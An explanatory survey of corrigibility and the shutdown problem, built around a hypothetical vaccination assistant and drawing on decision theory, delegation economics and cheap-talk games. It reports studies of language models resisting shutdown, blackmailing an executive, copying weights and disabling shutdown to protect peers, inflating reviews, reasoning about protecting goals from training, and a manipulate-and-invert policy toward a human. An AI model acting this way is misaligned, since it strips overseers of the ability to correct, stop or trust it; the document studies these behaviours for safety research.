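The off-switch game gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) wants something more reliable, an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when this means giving up something they value. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it prevents the pressing, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it presses the button itself. Ana's assistant would prevent the pressing, since 73.5 is more than 60. One proposed remedy, utility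 indifference, makes the two cases exactly equal in value.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such results do little to show that people could not stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. His main objection is that the results describe an agent nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI's preferences can likewise depend on whether someone has made a request.

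A request to stop can change an agent's mind because it is evidence. Suppose Ana's assistant thinks a plan is worth 4 but has one chance in a thousand of causing a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of going ahead is about 3. Suppose also that Ana would tell it to stop in 90 per cent of cases where the plan would cause a disaster, but only 1 per cent of other cases. If she tells it to stop, the probability of disaster rises to about 8 per cent and the expected value of going ahead falls to about −79, so the assistant should stop and should not want its off switch disabled.

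How much this helps depends on what the assistant believed before the request. If it had put the chance of disaster at one in ten million, the value of going ahead after the same request would be 3.99, and it would carry on. Thorstad replies that people can state their concern emphatically, and that anyone who expects an AI to keep going anyway must explain why it would be so badly confused or so indifferent to human wishes. That demand is fair when the danger is extreme and the person making the request can see it. The reply is less reassuring if the assistant is overconfident, or if it has learned that Ana often tells it to stop without good reason.

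Thorstad also argues that an agent may value doing as people ask, in which case Thornley's condition about interfering with the button fails. Whether an agent with exactly Ana's utility function values this depends on Ana. If she cares only about the number of vaccinations, her assistant attaches no separate value to obeying her.

Thorstad also considers a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramár about the goals that training might produce. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed optimally in training. In new situations, most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained systems do generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. The objection is persuasive, but Krakovna and Kramár's argument does not apply to an agent that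 already has its principal's utility function.

Thorstad warns that designs meant to remove resistance to shutdown can make agents less useful. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. If a short run collects one coin and a longer run collects two, such an agent chooses each half the time and averages 1.5 coins instead of the 2 it could have had. The loss grows with the value of the extra time.

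### Experiments on language models

Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which he considers the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

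In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a similar test, run to find out why models resist shutdown. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions. A run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next task immediately after learning that this would shut it down. Any other action, such as trying to save its answers first, counted as a failure.

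| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

Under the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The team concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. When Gemini was told to allow shutdown but did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to finish its task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

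In the comments on the post, one reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this reasoning, because shutdown would prevent a model from finishing its task. The experiment also supports that reading, since all resistance disappeared once the task was done and staying on had no further use. The two sides mainly disagree about how far the behaviour would spread. The post's defenders worry more about a goal that a model carries from task to task than about one that a user sets, and can limit, in a prompt.

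Neither test involves an agent that shares its user's utility function. A user who says that shutdown takes priority has revealed something about what she wants, so a model that keeps solving arithmetic problems puts the task she set ahead of her wishes. The models tested are also more than a year old. The tests do show that a language model can treat shutdown as an obstacle to a task even if no one trained it to preserve itself.

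A more direct test would vary what should matter to an agent with its principal's utility function, such as how good its replacement is. Anthropic came close to this in a 2025 experiment. Models working for a fictional company learned from its emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some doubted the claims about the replacement, which could give even an agent with the company's utility function a reason to resist. Others simply stated that self-preservation was critical, which could not give such an agent a reason to resist.

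*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) provides further evidence that a user's task cannot fully explain why models resist shutdown. Every model it tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect itself or another model from shutdown, although no user had given it that goal. The models inserted errors into their answers, changed system settings to disable shutdown, and copied model weights elsewhere. They did this for other models that they recognised as uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 per cent. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being* (2026) notes that a model that supervises other AI agents may give them inflated reviews if it thinks a bad one would lead to their shutdown. Inflated reviews would harm a company that wanted accurate ones, so a supervisor that shared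 the company's utility function would have a reason to be honest.

A model that complies in a test may not comply outside it. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that some agents that don't resist shutdown in one setting won't resist it in a sufficiently similar one. The result for nearly optimal agents has an exception, which they call playing dead. If the new setting contains a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but allows the agent to leave, a very small change can make the agent unsafe. For language models, they prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change. This limit may have little practical use for a system like Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose compliance rose from 7 to 100 per cent with a few sentences of instructions.

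### Protecting a goal from training

Retraining an assistant to have a different goal stops it from pursuing its current one, just as switching it off does. If the developer were about to train Ana's assistant, which shares her utility function, to care about the number of bookings instead of vaccinations, the assistant would have the same reason to object to this as to a bad replacement. But it would have reason to welcome training that made it better at getting people vaccinated.

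In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report reasoning of this sort in a current model. While reading transcripts of standard tests at the safety lab Apollo Research, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. They had not tried to elicit this, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

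GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. An agent that shared its principal's utility function and wanted to keep it would reason this way, but so would a model that was mistaken about its developers' wishes. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve misaligned goals, because a model could behave well in training so that training leaves its goals unchanged. A model's efforts to protect its goal do not show which kind of model it is, so developers would need evidence about the goal itself. They would also need to be able to correct the model if the goal turned out to be wrong, but both kinds of model would have reason to avoid a correction they believed was a mistake.

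## Taking decisions out of the principal's hands

An assistant that blocks a correction it thinks is a mistake overrules its principal, and it can have the same reason to overrule her on everyday matters. Suppose Ana's clinic has a van that can visit one of two villages each week. Ana and the assistant share a utility function that assigns 10 to visiting the village that needs it more and 0 to visiting the other. Ana picks the right village 80 per cent of the time. The assistant, which has the district's records, picks it 95 per cent of the time. Ana's choice is therefore worth 8 on average and the assistant's is worth 9.5, so the assistant gains an average of 1.5 by deciding for her.

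### Formal and real authority

Economists usually treat delegation as a trade-off, because the person who knows most about a decision often wants something different from the person it affects. The closer their interests, the more discretion the principal should allow, which political scientists call the ally principle. The principle has exceptions. For instance, when an agent must spend effort to become informed, a principal sometimes does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. But if an assistant shares Ana's utility function, the principle seems to justify letting it decide everything it knows more about than she does.

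*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. If a manager signs whatever her staff propose because she has no time to study it, she has formal authority and they have real authority.

In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. She learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and he learns it with probability *e*. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps the right to decide, she chooses her favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts his proposal. If she delegates, he chooses his favourite when he is informed and otherwise accepts hers. Leaving aside the cost of becoming informed,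 the two arrangements give her

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\alpha B \quad\text{and}\quad e\alpha B + (1-e)\,EB.$$

The principal gains *eE*(1 − α)*B* by keeping authority instead of delegating, so the right to decide matters only when both parties are informed and prefer different options. With *B* = 100, *E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.8 and α = 0.7, she gets 78 by keeping authority and 66 by delegating. If the parties share a utility function, α = 1 and she gets 90 either way.

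Aghion and Tirole's main reason for a principal to give up formal authority also disappears. In their model, subordinates work harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them, but an agent loses nothing when a principal with the same goal overrules it.

The equality at α = 1 depends on the assumption that each party learns either everything or nothing. Two informed parties with the same goal then never disagree. Ana and her assistant are both only partly informed about the villages, so they can disagree, and it matters again who decides. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) cites a result that, under standard conditions, a person willingly delegates her decisions to an expert if and only if she would adopt the expert's probabilities on learning them. Ana should therefore let the assistant choose if its 95 per cent confidence in the northern village would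 make her 95 per cent confident too, but not if she knows about a closed road that the assistant may have overlooked.

A principal can also lose real authority without giving up the right to decide. With α = 1, the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model studies the projects until the marginal cost of doing so equals (1 − *e*)*B*. Let *B* be 100 and the marginal cost be 100*E*/(1 − *E*). If the assistant is informed half the time (*e* = 0.5), Ana studies enough to be informed a third of the time. If the assistant is informed 90 per cent of the time, she is informed only 9 per cent of the time and approves nearly everything without knowing whether it is right. This is a sensible use of her time under the shared utility function, but it makes it harder for her to notice if the assistant's information gets worse, or if the assistant never shared her utility function.

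Requiring a human decision also has drawbacks. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) studies a principal who can act on an algorithm's prediction or delegate to a human who has private information but whose interests may differ from hers. The principal never does worse when the human's interests are closer to hers, which is consistent with the ally principle. But when the human's alignment and the prediction are both imperfect, requiring the human to always decide leads to worse decisions about some of the people affected.

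### Obeying an order that may be a mistake

Now suppose the assistant has no records and can learn which village matters more only from Ana's orders. She knows the answer, and it doesn't change, but each week she has a 20 per cent chance of naming the wrong village by mistake. An assistant that always obeys averages 8 a week.

By the third week, the assistant can do better by choosing the village she has named most often. That week, it overrules her only when her first two orders agree and the third differs, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The village she named twice is then the right one with probability 0.8, so the assistant's choice is worth 8 and her latest order 2. The average gain is 0.16 × 6 = 0.96. After many weeks, the assistant is practically certain of the right village, so it gets 10 a week and follows 80 per cent of her orders.

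*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves general versions of these results. It models an assistance game in which the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the expected reward it earns beyond what it would get by obeying. A robot that makes the best use of the human's orders never has a negative autonomy advantage, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are optimal. It obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational, so requiring complete obedience from a robot with a correct model gives up value whenever the human makes mistakes.

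The result reverses easily if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose Ana's third order sends the van south because the northern road has flooded, but the assistant's model doesn't include roads. The assistant assumes her order is a mistake, sends the van north and earns nothing, whereas obeying would have earned 10.

Milli and colleagues simulated such errors with robots that chose among ten actions for a human who cared about ten features. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could end up with less reward than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still earned more reward than a blindly obedient robot.

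Milli and colleagues also designed a robot that looks for signs of missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, on its own, makes sense under some preferences that it can represent. If too many do not, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than an ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The check would not detect the missing feature in the flood example, however, because an order to go south makes sense for someone who prefers the southern village. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

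A robot can also object without overruling anyone. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) discusses a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it is not safe, and a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital faster. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. The paper proposes a chain of command that lets the user override a machine's objection. Ana's assistant could point out that she chose the north twice before and ask whether she is sure. If she answers correctly on reflection, asking is worth 10 minus the utility lost by interrupting her, whether she made a slip or knew about the flood. Asking is therefore better than both obeying and overruling her as long as the interruption loses less than 2.

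### Stopping at the right time without being under control

In the van example, taking the decision away from Ana changes where the van goes. An assistant can also take away her control without changing any outcome. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give definitions that bring this out. In their model, an AI system first acts in a way that may influence a human. She then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and it decides whether to comply. Let *H* = 0 stand for a request to shut down, *S* = 0 for the event that the system and any agents it has created actually shut down, and *U* for the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They define the following terms:

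- Obedience: the system is certain to shut down if the human asks, $P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the system proceed has lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.
- Shutdown instructability: the system is obedient and cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant.
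- Shutdown alignment: the system is certain to shut down whenever proceeding has lower expected utility than shutting down, given what the human knows, whether or not she asks.
- Non-obstruction: the human does at least as well with the system as by shutting it down, and this would remain true if her utility function and behaviour changed in certain ways.

Caution rules out one way an obedient assistant could avoid being shut down. If Ana's assistant moved all the patient records into a system that only it could run, switching it off would be a disaster. A vigilant Ana would then never ask it to shut down, so it could keep running without ever disobeying her.

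Every shutdown-instructable system is shutdown-aligned, but the converse is false. Carey and Everitt show this with a policy that manipulates the human and then inverts her instruction. In a version with Ana, the assistant has a plan equally likely to be worth +4 or −4 to her. An honest assistant describes the plan accurately and does as she says. A manipulative one misleads her about the plan so that she asks for the opposite of what she would want, and then does the opposite of what she asks.

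| Value of the plan | Her request to the honest assistant | Her request to the manipulative assistant | What both assistants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | continue | stop | continue |
| −4 | stop | continue | stop |

Both assistants stop exactly when they should, and both earn 2 on average. But the manipulative assistant disobeys every request. Ana even counts as vigilant, because vigilance depends on how her request compares with what the assistant is actually going to do, and the assistant was going to stop the bad plan anyway.

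An assistant that shares Ana's utility function and knows her values has no reason to prefer the honest policy to the manipulative one if nothing else in the function distinguishes them. If manipulating her were even slightly more convenient, the assistant would prefer to do that.

Manipulation can do serious damage if the agent misjudges how the human will react. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a human prefers one of three options, and an assistance-game agent believes it can manipulate her into naming the next option on the list. Asking her honestly gets the agent 2/3 whether or not this belief is right. If it is right, the agent gets slightly more by manipulating her and counting back one from her answer. If it is wrong and she names her true favourite, the agent picks the wrong option and gets −2/3, which is worse than shutting down.

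The two kinds of assistant also differ when the human's values change. In Carey and Everitt's example, if she comes to care only about whether the system obeys her, the manipulate-and-invert policy gives her a utility of −1, while shutting the system down gives her 0, so the policy is obstructive. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in her values and behaviour that keeps her vigilant.

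An agent that really shared its principal's utility function would change its policy when her values changed, but only if it found out about the change. An obedient agent doesn't need to know that her values have changed, because it will change its policy when she asks.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned system must let the human give accurate instructions, and then follow them, if it meets four conditions: it is cautious, does not shut down in every case, reliably controls its own shutdown, and is unsure enough about her values that shutdown might be right whenever she asks for it. This is consistent with the off-switch game, where the robot's uncertainty about the human's utility gives it a reason to wait for her decision. The result offers no protection from a system that already knows her utility function, because that system lacks the required uncertainty. Carey and Everitt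 accept that instructions would be largely unnecessary if designers had that function and could build a system to maximise it, so their case for instructability is strongest when nobody can confirm that a system has the right function.

Even a shutdown-instructable system can manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, if it does enough good to make up for the manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

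### If the principal values deciding

Ana may value making decisions herself. If so, her utility function includes this value, and so does the assistant's. If choosing the village herself is worth 2 to her, the total utility when she chooses is 8 + 2 = 10. This is more than the 9.5 the assistant could achieve by choosing for her, so it leaves the choice to her.

Sharing this value protects her only while the stakes are small. If the right village were worth 100 instead of 10, her choice would be worth 82 and the assistant's 95, so the assistant would take over. In general, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that Ana and the assistant choose correctly, *v* the value of a correct choice, and *k* the value she puts on deciding. The assistant takes the decision whenever

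$$(q-p)\,v > k.$$

If Ana accepts these figures, she has little to complain about, since she would hand over the decision if the assistant asked. But suppose the assistant is overconfident and is right only 75 per cent of the time. If it takes the decision, she gets 75 instead of 82. The value she places on deciding was too small to guard against this mistake. It reflects only how much she cares about choosing the village herself, and she can care very little about that and still have good reason to check the assistant's choice.

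The result also depends on exactly what she values. If she only wants the van to go where she orders it, the assistant can get her to order it to the village the assistant prefers. That outcome is worth 95 + 2 = 97, so steering her order is better than ignoring it. The assistant could steer her by showing her the records, which few people would object to, or by deceiving her. To rule out deception, the utility function would have to assign value to her deciding for her own reasons, which is much harder to specify than whether the van followed her order.

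Ana may also care about how much control she keeps in total. Suppose the assistant could improve each of her 100 decisions a year by 3. Ana loses 2 for every decision she does not make, and a further 200 if she makes none at all. Taking every decision would reduce utility by 100, while taking 99 of them would raise it by 99, so an assistant with this utility function would leave her one decision a year. Anyone who finds this absurd has to conclude that Ana's real utility function is different, perhaps because the loss grows steadily as she has fewer decisions left to make.

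Some people would object to trading off the right to decide against better results. They would say that an assistant is not entitled to overrule a competent adult about her own affairs, however much better the results would be. No finite value of *k* can represent this view if the stakes can grow without limit.

### Putting deference first

A lexicographic utility can represent such a view. It is a list of utility functions in order of priority, in which a later function matters only when options tie on all the earlier ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* puts compliance with shutdown instructions first and usefulness below it.

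The paper starts with a robot whose utility is the sum of its utility for a task and its utility for being on or off. It proves that such a robot can always comply, without ever blocking or causing a shutdown, only if the value of being off depends on what the human has just commanded. One solution is to add a bonus γ for complying that is larger than anything the robot could gain from its task. But the required γ grows with the number of tasks, and an infinite γ would make all compliant actions equally good, so the robot could not tell which were useful. The paper therefore uses a lexicographic utility, which avoids both problems.

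Strict priorities have strange implications when outcomes are uncertain. The paper points out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because any drive risks a fatal accident. It argues that shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. But the same difficulty arises if compliance is uncertain. A robot that compared actions by their probability of compliance would give up any number of vaccinations to raise that probability from 99.998 to 99.999 per cent.

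Whether an agent that always puts compliance first still shares its principal's utility function depends on what the principal wants. According to the paper, a person who says "shut down" prefers that the robot shut down. This is usually right, but Ana might want the assistant to ignore an accidental command if obeying it would let a patient die. An assistant that put compliance first even then would not share her utility function.

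The same paper argues that agents should also represent incomplete preferences. Suppose Ana cares about vaccinations and about her staff's free evenings, but has no exchange rate between them. She may choose an evening clinic one day and the free evenings another. An assistant that fits a single utility function to these choices will treat the variation as error. The paper proves that the assistant will never defer if it also has no uncertainty about the fitted function. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that kept only one best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

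The proposed remedy is to let Ana say that the options are incomparable and to keep her two concerns as separate utility functions. The assistant's acting alone then beats deferring to her only if it is better by one function and no worse by the other, which never happens if Ana is rational. However, the theorem doesn't show that deferring beats acting alone, so designers still have to specify what the assistant does when neither is better. The remedy also replaces the single shared utility function with a shared list of functions.

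Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds deference to the agent's utility without claiming that the human shares it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five functions, which reward it, in order of decreasing weight, for:

1. waiting for the human's decision;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding actions that close off future options;
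5. being useful at its task.

The weights have to be far enough apart. If *B* is the largest possible size of the task utility and α₁ to α₅ are the weights, one condition is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

This makes the penalty for not waiting larger than anything the agent could gain on the other functions. Nayebi proves that under this and two similar conditions, every optimal policy in a one-round off-switch game waits whenever it can, keeps the switch working and doesn't lie. It pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. The result holds regardless of what each party knows or how often the human errs. If the agent has to learn the five functions, its probability of failing in a single round is at most proportional to the size of its errors. Another theorem extends the result to longer interactions and to agents that create other agents.

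In the File Deletion Game, an agent built this way would wait for the human whichever type of code it has. Without messages, this reduces the average payoff from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi's agent can send messages, and if it tells her which type it has, the payoff rises to 2. The payoff lost by deferring therefore depends largely on how much the agent can tell the human and how well she uses that information.

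Deference alone does not guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that one agent can wait and tell the truth yet leave the human worse off on average, and that another can benefit her while violating these requirements. To guarantee that the agent benefits her, he must assume that she is vigilant and that shutting the agent down is safe. The truthfulness function also does not reward disclosure, since an agent that says nothing has told no lies.

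Nayebi's agent does not share its principal's utility function, even if its fifth function, the task function, matches hers exactly. In an emergency, it would wait for Ana's answer even when both it and Ana would want it to act if they knew all the facts. This is a loss, but the same design ensures that the agent still defers if its task function turns out to be wrong.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent can safely decide for itself when to ask. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. She can correct an action only if the agent asks while she is overseeing it. The paper assumes that the interaction is a Markov potential game, meaning that whenever one player gains by changing only its own policy, one shared function rises by the same amount. It also assumes that any part of the human's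 payoff outside this function does not fall when the agent stops asking. Under these assumptions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the human does not lose.

When both players have identical rewards, the two assumptions hold automatically, but the theorem then reduces to the claim that whatever raises the common payoff raises it for both. Ana learns nothing new from it about an assistant that shares her utility function. If each player's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to acting alone, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, so a small difference in rewards can allow a large loss.

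Overman and Bayati's experiments used a shared reward that penalises asking and overseeing as well as unsafe actions. They trained an agent to cross a grid and then added lava to its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The pair learned to ask and oversee about 28 per cent of the time, and the agent stopped entering the lava. The method also reduced safety violations in 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, although a language model played the human in those tasks.

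This agent exactly shares a reward function that the designers wrote. On the grid, the function consists only of penalties for safety violations and for using human attention, plus a small penalty for each step. In the office and household tasks, it also gives fixed rewards for outcomes such as full success or a safe halt. It leaves out anything else the principal wants. The human can intervene only if the agent asks, so an agent that mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one will go ahead without her.

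## Cheap talk when speaker and listener want the same thing

An assistant that never asks for permission can still tell its principal what it knows. In the File Deletion Game, one message about the type of code prevented every mistake, as long as the human and the assistant both knew what it meant. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't directly affect anyone's payoff and aren't binding. A shared utility function removes the usual reason to distrust them, but the listener may still ignore or misunderstand them.

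### How a conflict of interest limits talk

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a speaker who knows something and a listener who acts on what she hears. Suppose Ana's clinic will need θ hundred doses next month, where every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An adviser knows θ and sends her a message, and she then orders *a* hundred doses. Their utilities are

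$$U_{\text{Ana}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad U_{\text{adviser}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The number *b* is the adviser's bias. An adviser who works for the vaccine supplier might want her to order 10 more doses than she needs, which makes *b* = 0.1. The message appears in neither formula.

In equilibrium, the adviser sends the message that is best for it given how Ana responds, and Ana places the order that is best for her given what she learns about θ from the message. With squared losses, her best order is the average value of θ across the cases in which the adviser would send that message.

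A biased speaker cannot report θ exactly and be believed. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example in which θ is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 3/16. If the listener believed every report, a speaker who saw 0 would get an action 3/16 below its ideal by telling the truth, but only 1/16 above it by reporting 1/4. The speaker would therefore exaggerate, and the listener would be wrong to believe it.

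When θ can take any value between 0 and 1, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. At the boundary θₙ between two intervals, it must be indifferent between the orders that Ana would place for each. Her orders are the midpoints of the intervals, so both midpoints must be equally far from θₙ + *b*. This gives

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b,$$

which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it.

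With *b* = 0.1, two intervals must have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The adviser says "low" if Ana needs fewer than 30 doses and "high" if she needs more, and she orders 15 or 65. If she needs exactly 30, the adviser would like her to order 40, which is 25 away from either order. Three intervals would not fit, because the second and third alone would total more than 1.2. Ana's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no message, she would always order 50 doses and her average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

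In general, *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. This gives the thresholds that *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) uses:

| Bias *b* | Largest possible number of intervals |
|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 |
| 1/12 up to 1/4 | 2 |
| 1/24 up to 1/12 | 3 |
| 1/40 up to 1/24 | 4 |

An adviser who wants Ana to order 25 doses too many therefore can't tell her anything useful. This also hurts the adviser, because its average loss is hers plus *b*². Before it learns θ, it too would prefer an equilibrium with more intervals. Sobel and Crawford conclude that talk is more informative when interests are closer, as long as both parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals.

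However, useful talk is not evidence of a shared goal. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and cares only about making a sale. Truthfully saying which good is better raises his chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, so the buyer can believe him even though he doesn't care whether she benefits.

### Exact reports without a bias

If *b* = 0, all the intervals have the same length and there can be any number of them. With *N* intervals, the average loss is 1/(12*N*²), which approaches zero as *N* grows. The adviser can also report θ exactly. Ana then orders exactly what she needs, and both get the highest possible utility, so neither could gain by acting differently.

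The same argument works for any utility function that the speaker and listener share, since the listener's best action once she knows the truth is also best for the speaker. It also works if they only rank her actions the same way in every state, because the relative sizes of their utilities matter when she chooses under uncertainty, and an exact report removes that uncertainty.

A speaker with a small bias can still report exactly if the possible values of θ are far enough apart. In Wolitzky's example with four values, honest reporting remains an equilibrium if the bias *b* is at most 1/8, because the smallest exaggeration would overshoot the speaker's ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short of it. On a continuous scale, any positive bias rules out exact reports, because the speaker can always gain by exaggerating a little.

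Ana must also know that her assistant has no bias. Suppose she needs either 20 or 80 doses, with equal probability. She is 90 per cent sure that the assistant shares her utility function and reports the truth, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it works for the supplier and always says 80. If it says 80, she should put the probability that she needs 80 at 0.5/0.55, or 91 per cent, and order about 75. If the assistant is honest, that order is about five doses too small. The assistant can't fix this by saying that it shares her goals, because an assistant working for the supplier would say the same.

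### Babbling

Even a speaker and listener who know that they want the same thing can fail to communicate. Suppose Ana ignores every message and always orders 50 doses. The assistant then gains nothing by reporting accurately, so it may as well report numbers at random. And if its reports are random, Ana is right to ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has such a "babbling equilibrium". Two parties who each adapt only to what the other currently does can remain stuck in it, even when a better pair of policies exists.

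Babbling is less likely between parties who already share a language. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) discusses a condition called "no incentive to separate", which requires that a speaker who sees the lowest possible value of θ would not prefer the listener to know it. Babbling violates this condition in Ana's case, since an assistant that knew she needed no doses would want to tell her so. Wolitzky credits Chen, Kartik and Sobel with showing that the condition holds for biased speakers if a few speakers always tell the literal truth, a few listeners always believe what they hear, and both messages and actions rise with θ.

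### Signals that get stuck

The philosopher David Lewis introduced a simpler game in 1969 to explain how signals acquire meanings. A sender sees which of several equally likely states has occurred and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get 1 if the act is right for the state and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the assistant can show Ana a red, yellow or blue light, none of which has a meaning yet. Either the refrigerator has failed and she should call a repairer, or doses are running out and she should order more, or all is well and she should do nothing. They would always succeed if each state had its own colour.

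*Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2010) describes another equilibrium for three states, called partial pooling. In Ana's case, the assistant shows red for both problems, and yellow or blue when all is well. When Ana sees red, she sometimes calls the repairer and sometimes orders doses. When she sees yellow or blue, she does nothing. They always succeed when all is well, but in only half of the other cases on average, so their payoff is 2/3.

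Neither can improve this alone. If the assistant began to show blue for a failed refrigerator, Ana would do nothing. If Ana began to call the repairer when she saw blue, she would call when nothing had failed, because the assistant would still be using blue to mean that all is well. They could use the spare colour to report a failed refrigerator, but both would have to change its meaning at the same time.

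Huttegger and colleagues simulated large populations in which more successful strategies become more common. In the three-state game, about 4.7 per cent of random starting points led to partial pooling. With two states, almost every starting point leads to perfect signalling. Occasional random changes of strategy also make perfect signalling more likely. Suppose, for example, that by chance the assistant stops using blue and Ana always orders doses in response to red. The assistant then loses nothing by trying blue for a failed refrigerator, and Ana can learn what blue means.

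Individual learners get stuck more often. In urn learning, a player has an urn of coloured balls for each situation, draws a ball to decide what to do, and adds another of the same colour after a success. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, studied when such learners arrive at perfect signalling, and in later simulations found that they failed to do so in 9.6 per cent of runs with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight.

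Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, prove that these learners can fail even though their expected payoff rises on average at every step. With positive probability, they settle permanently on a code with synonyms (several signals for one state) and bottlenecks (one signal for several states). The theorem covers every code except those in which a state with several signals shares one of them with another state. In the partial pooling example, yellow and blue are synonyms and red is a bottleneck, but no state has both problems, so learners can settle on that code.

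These learners are much simpler than a person or a language model, and they start with no shared words. An assistant that writes English is more likely to have this problem with distinctions that are new to both parties than with familiar ones. Ana may use "urgent" for two kinds of message without noticing that the assistant's reports could separate them. Even if their shared reward rises throughout training, they may never learn to make the distinction.

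### Choosing what to leave out

Even with a perfect code, the listener may not have time to hear everything there is to report. If the assistant can choose between only two messages about θ, the best plan is to say whether Ana needs more or fewer than 50 doses. She then orders 75 or 25, and her average loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. With four possible messages, it would be about 0.005.

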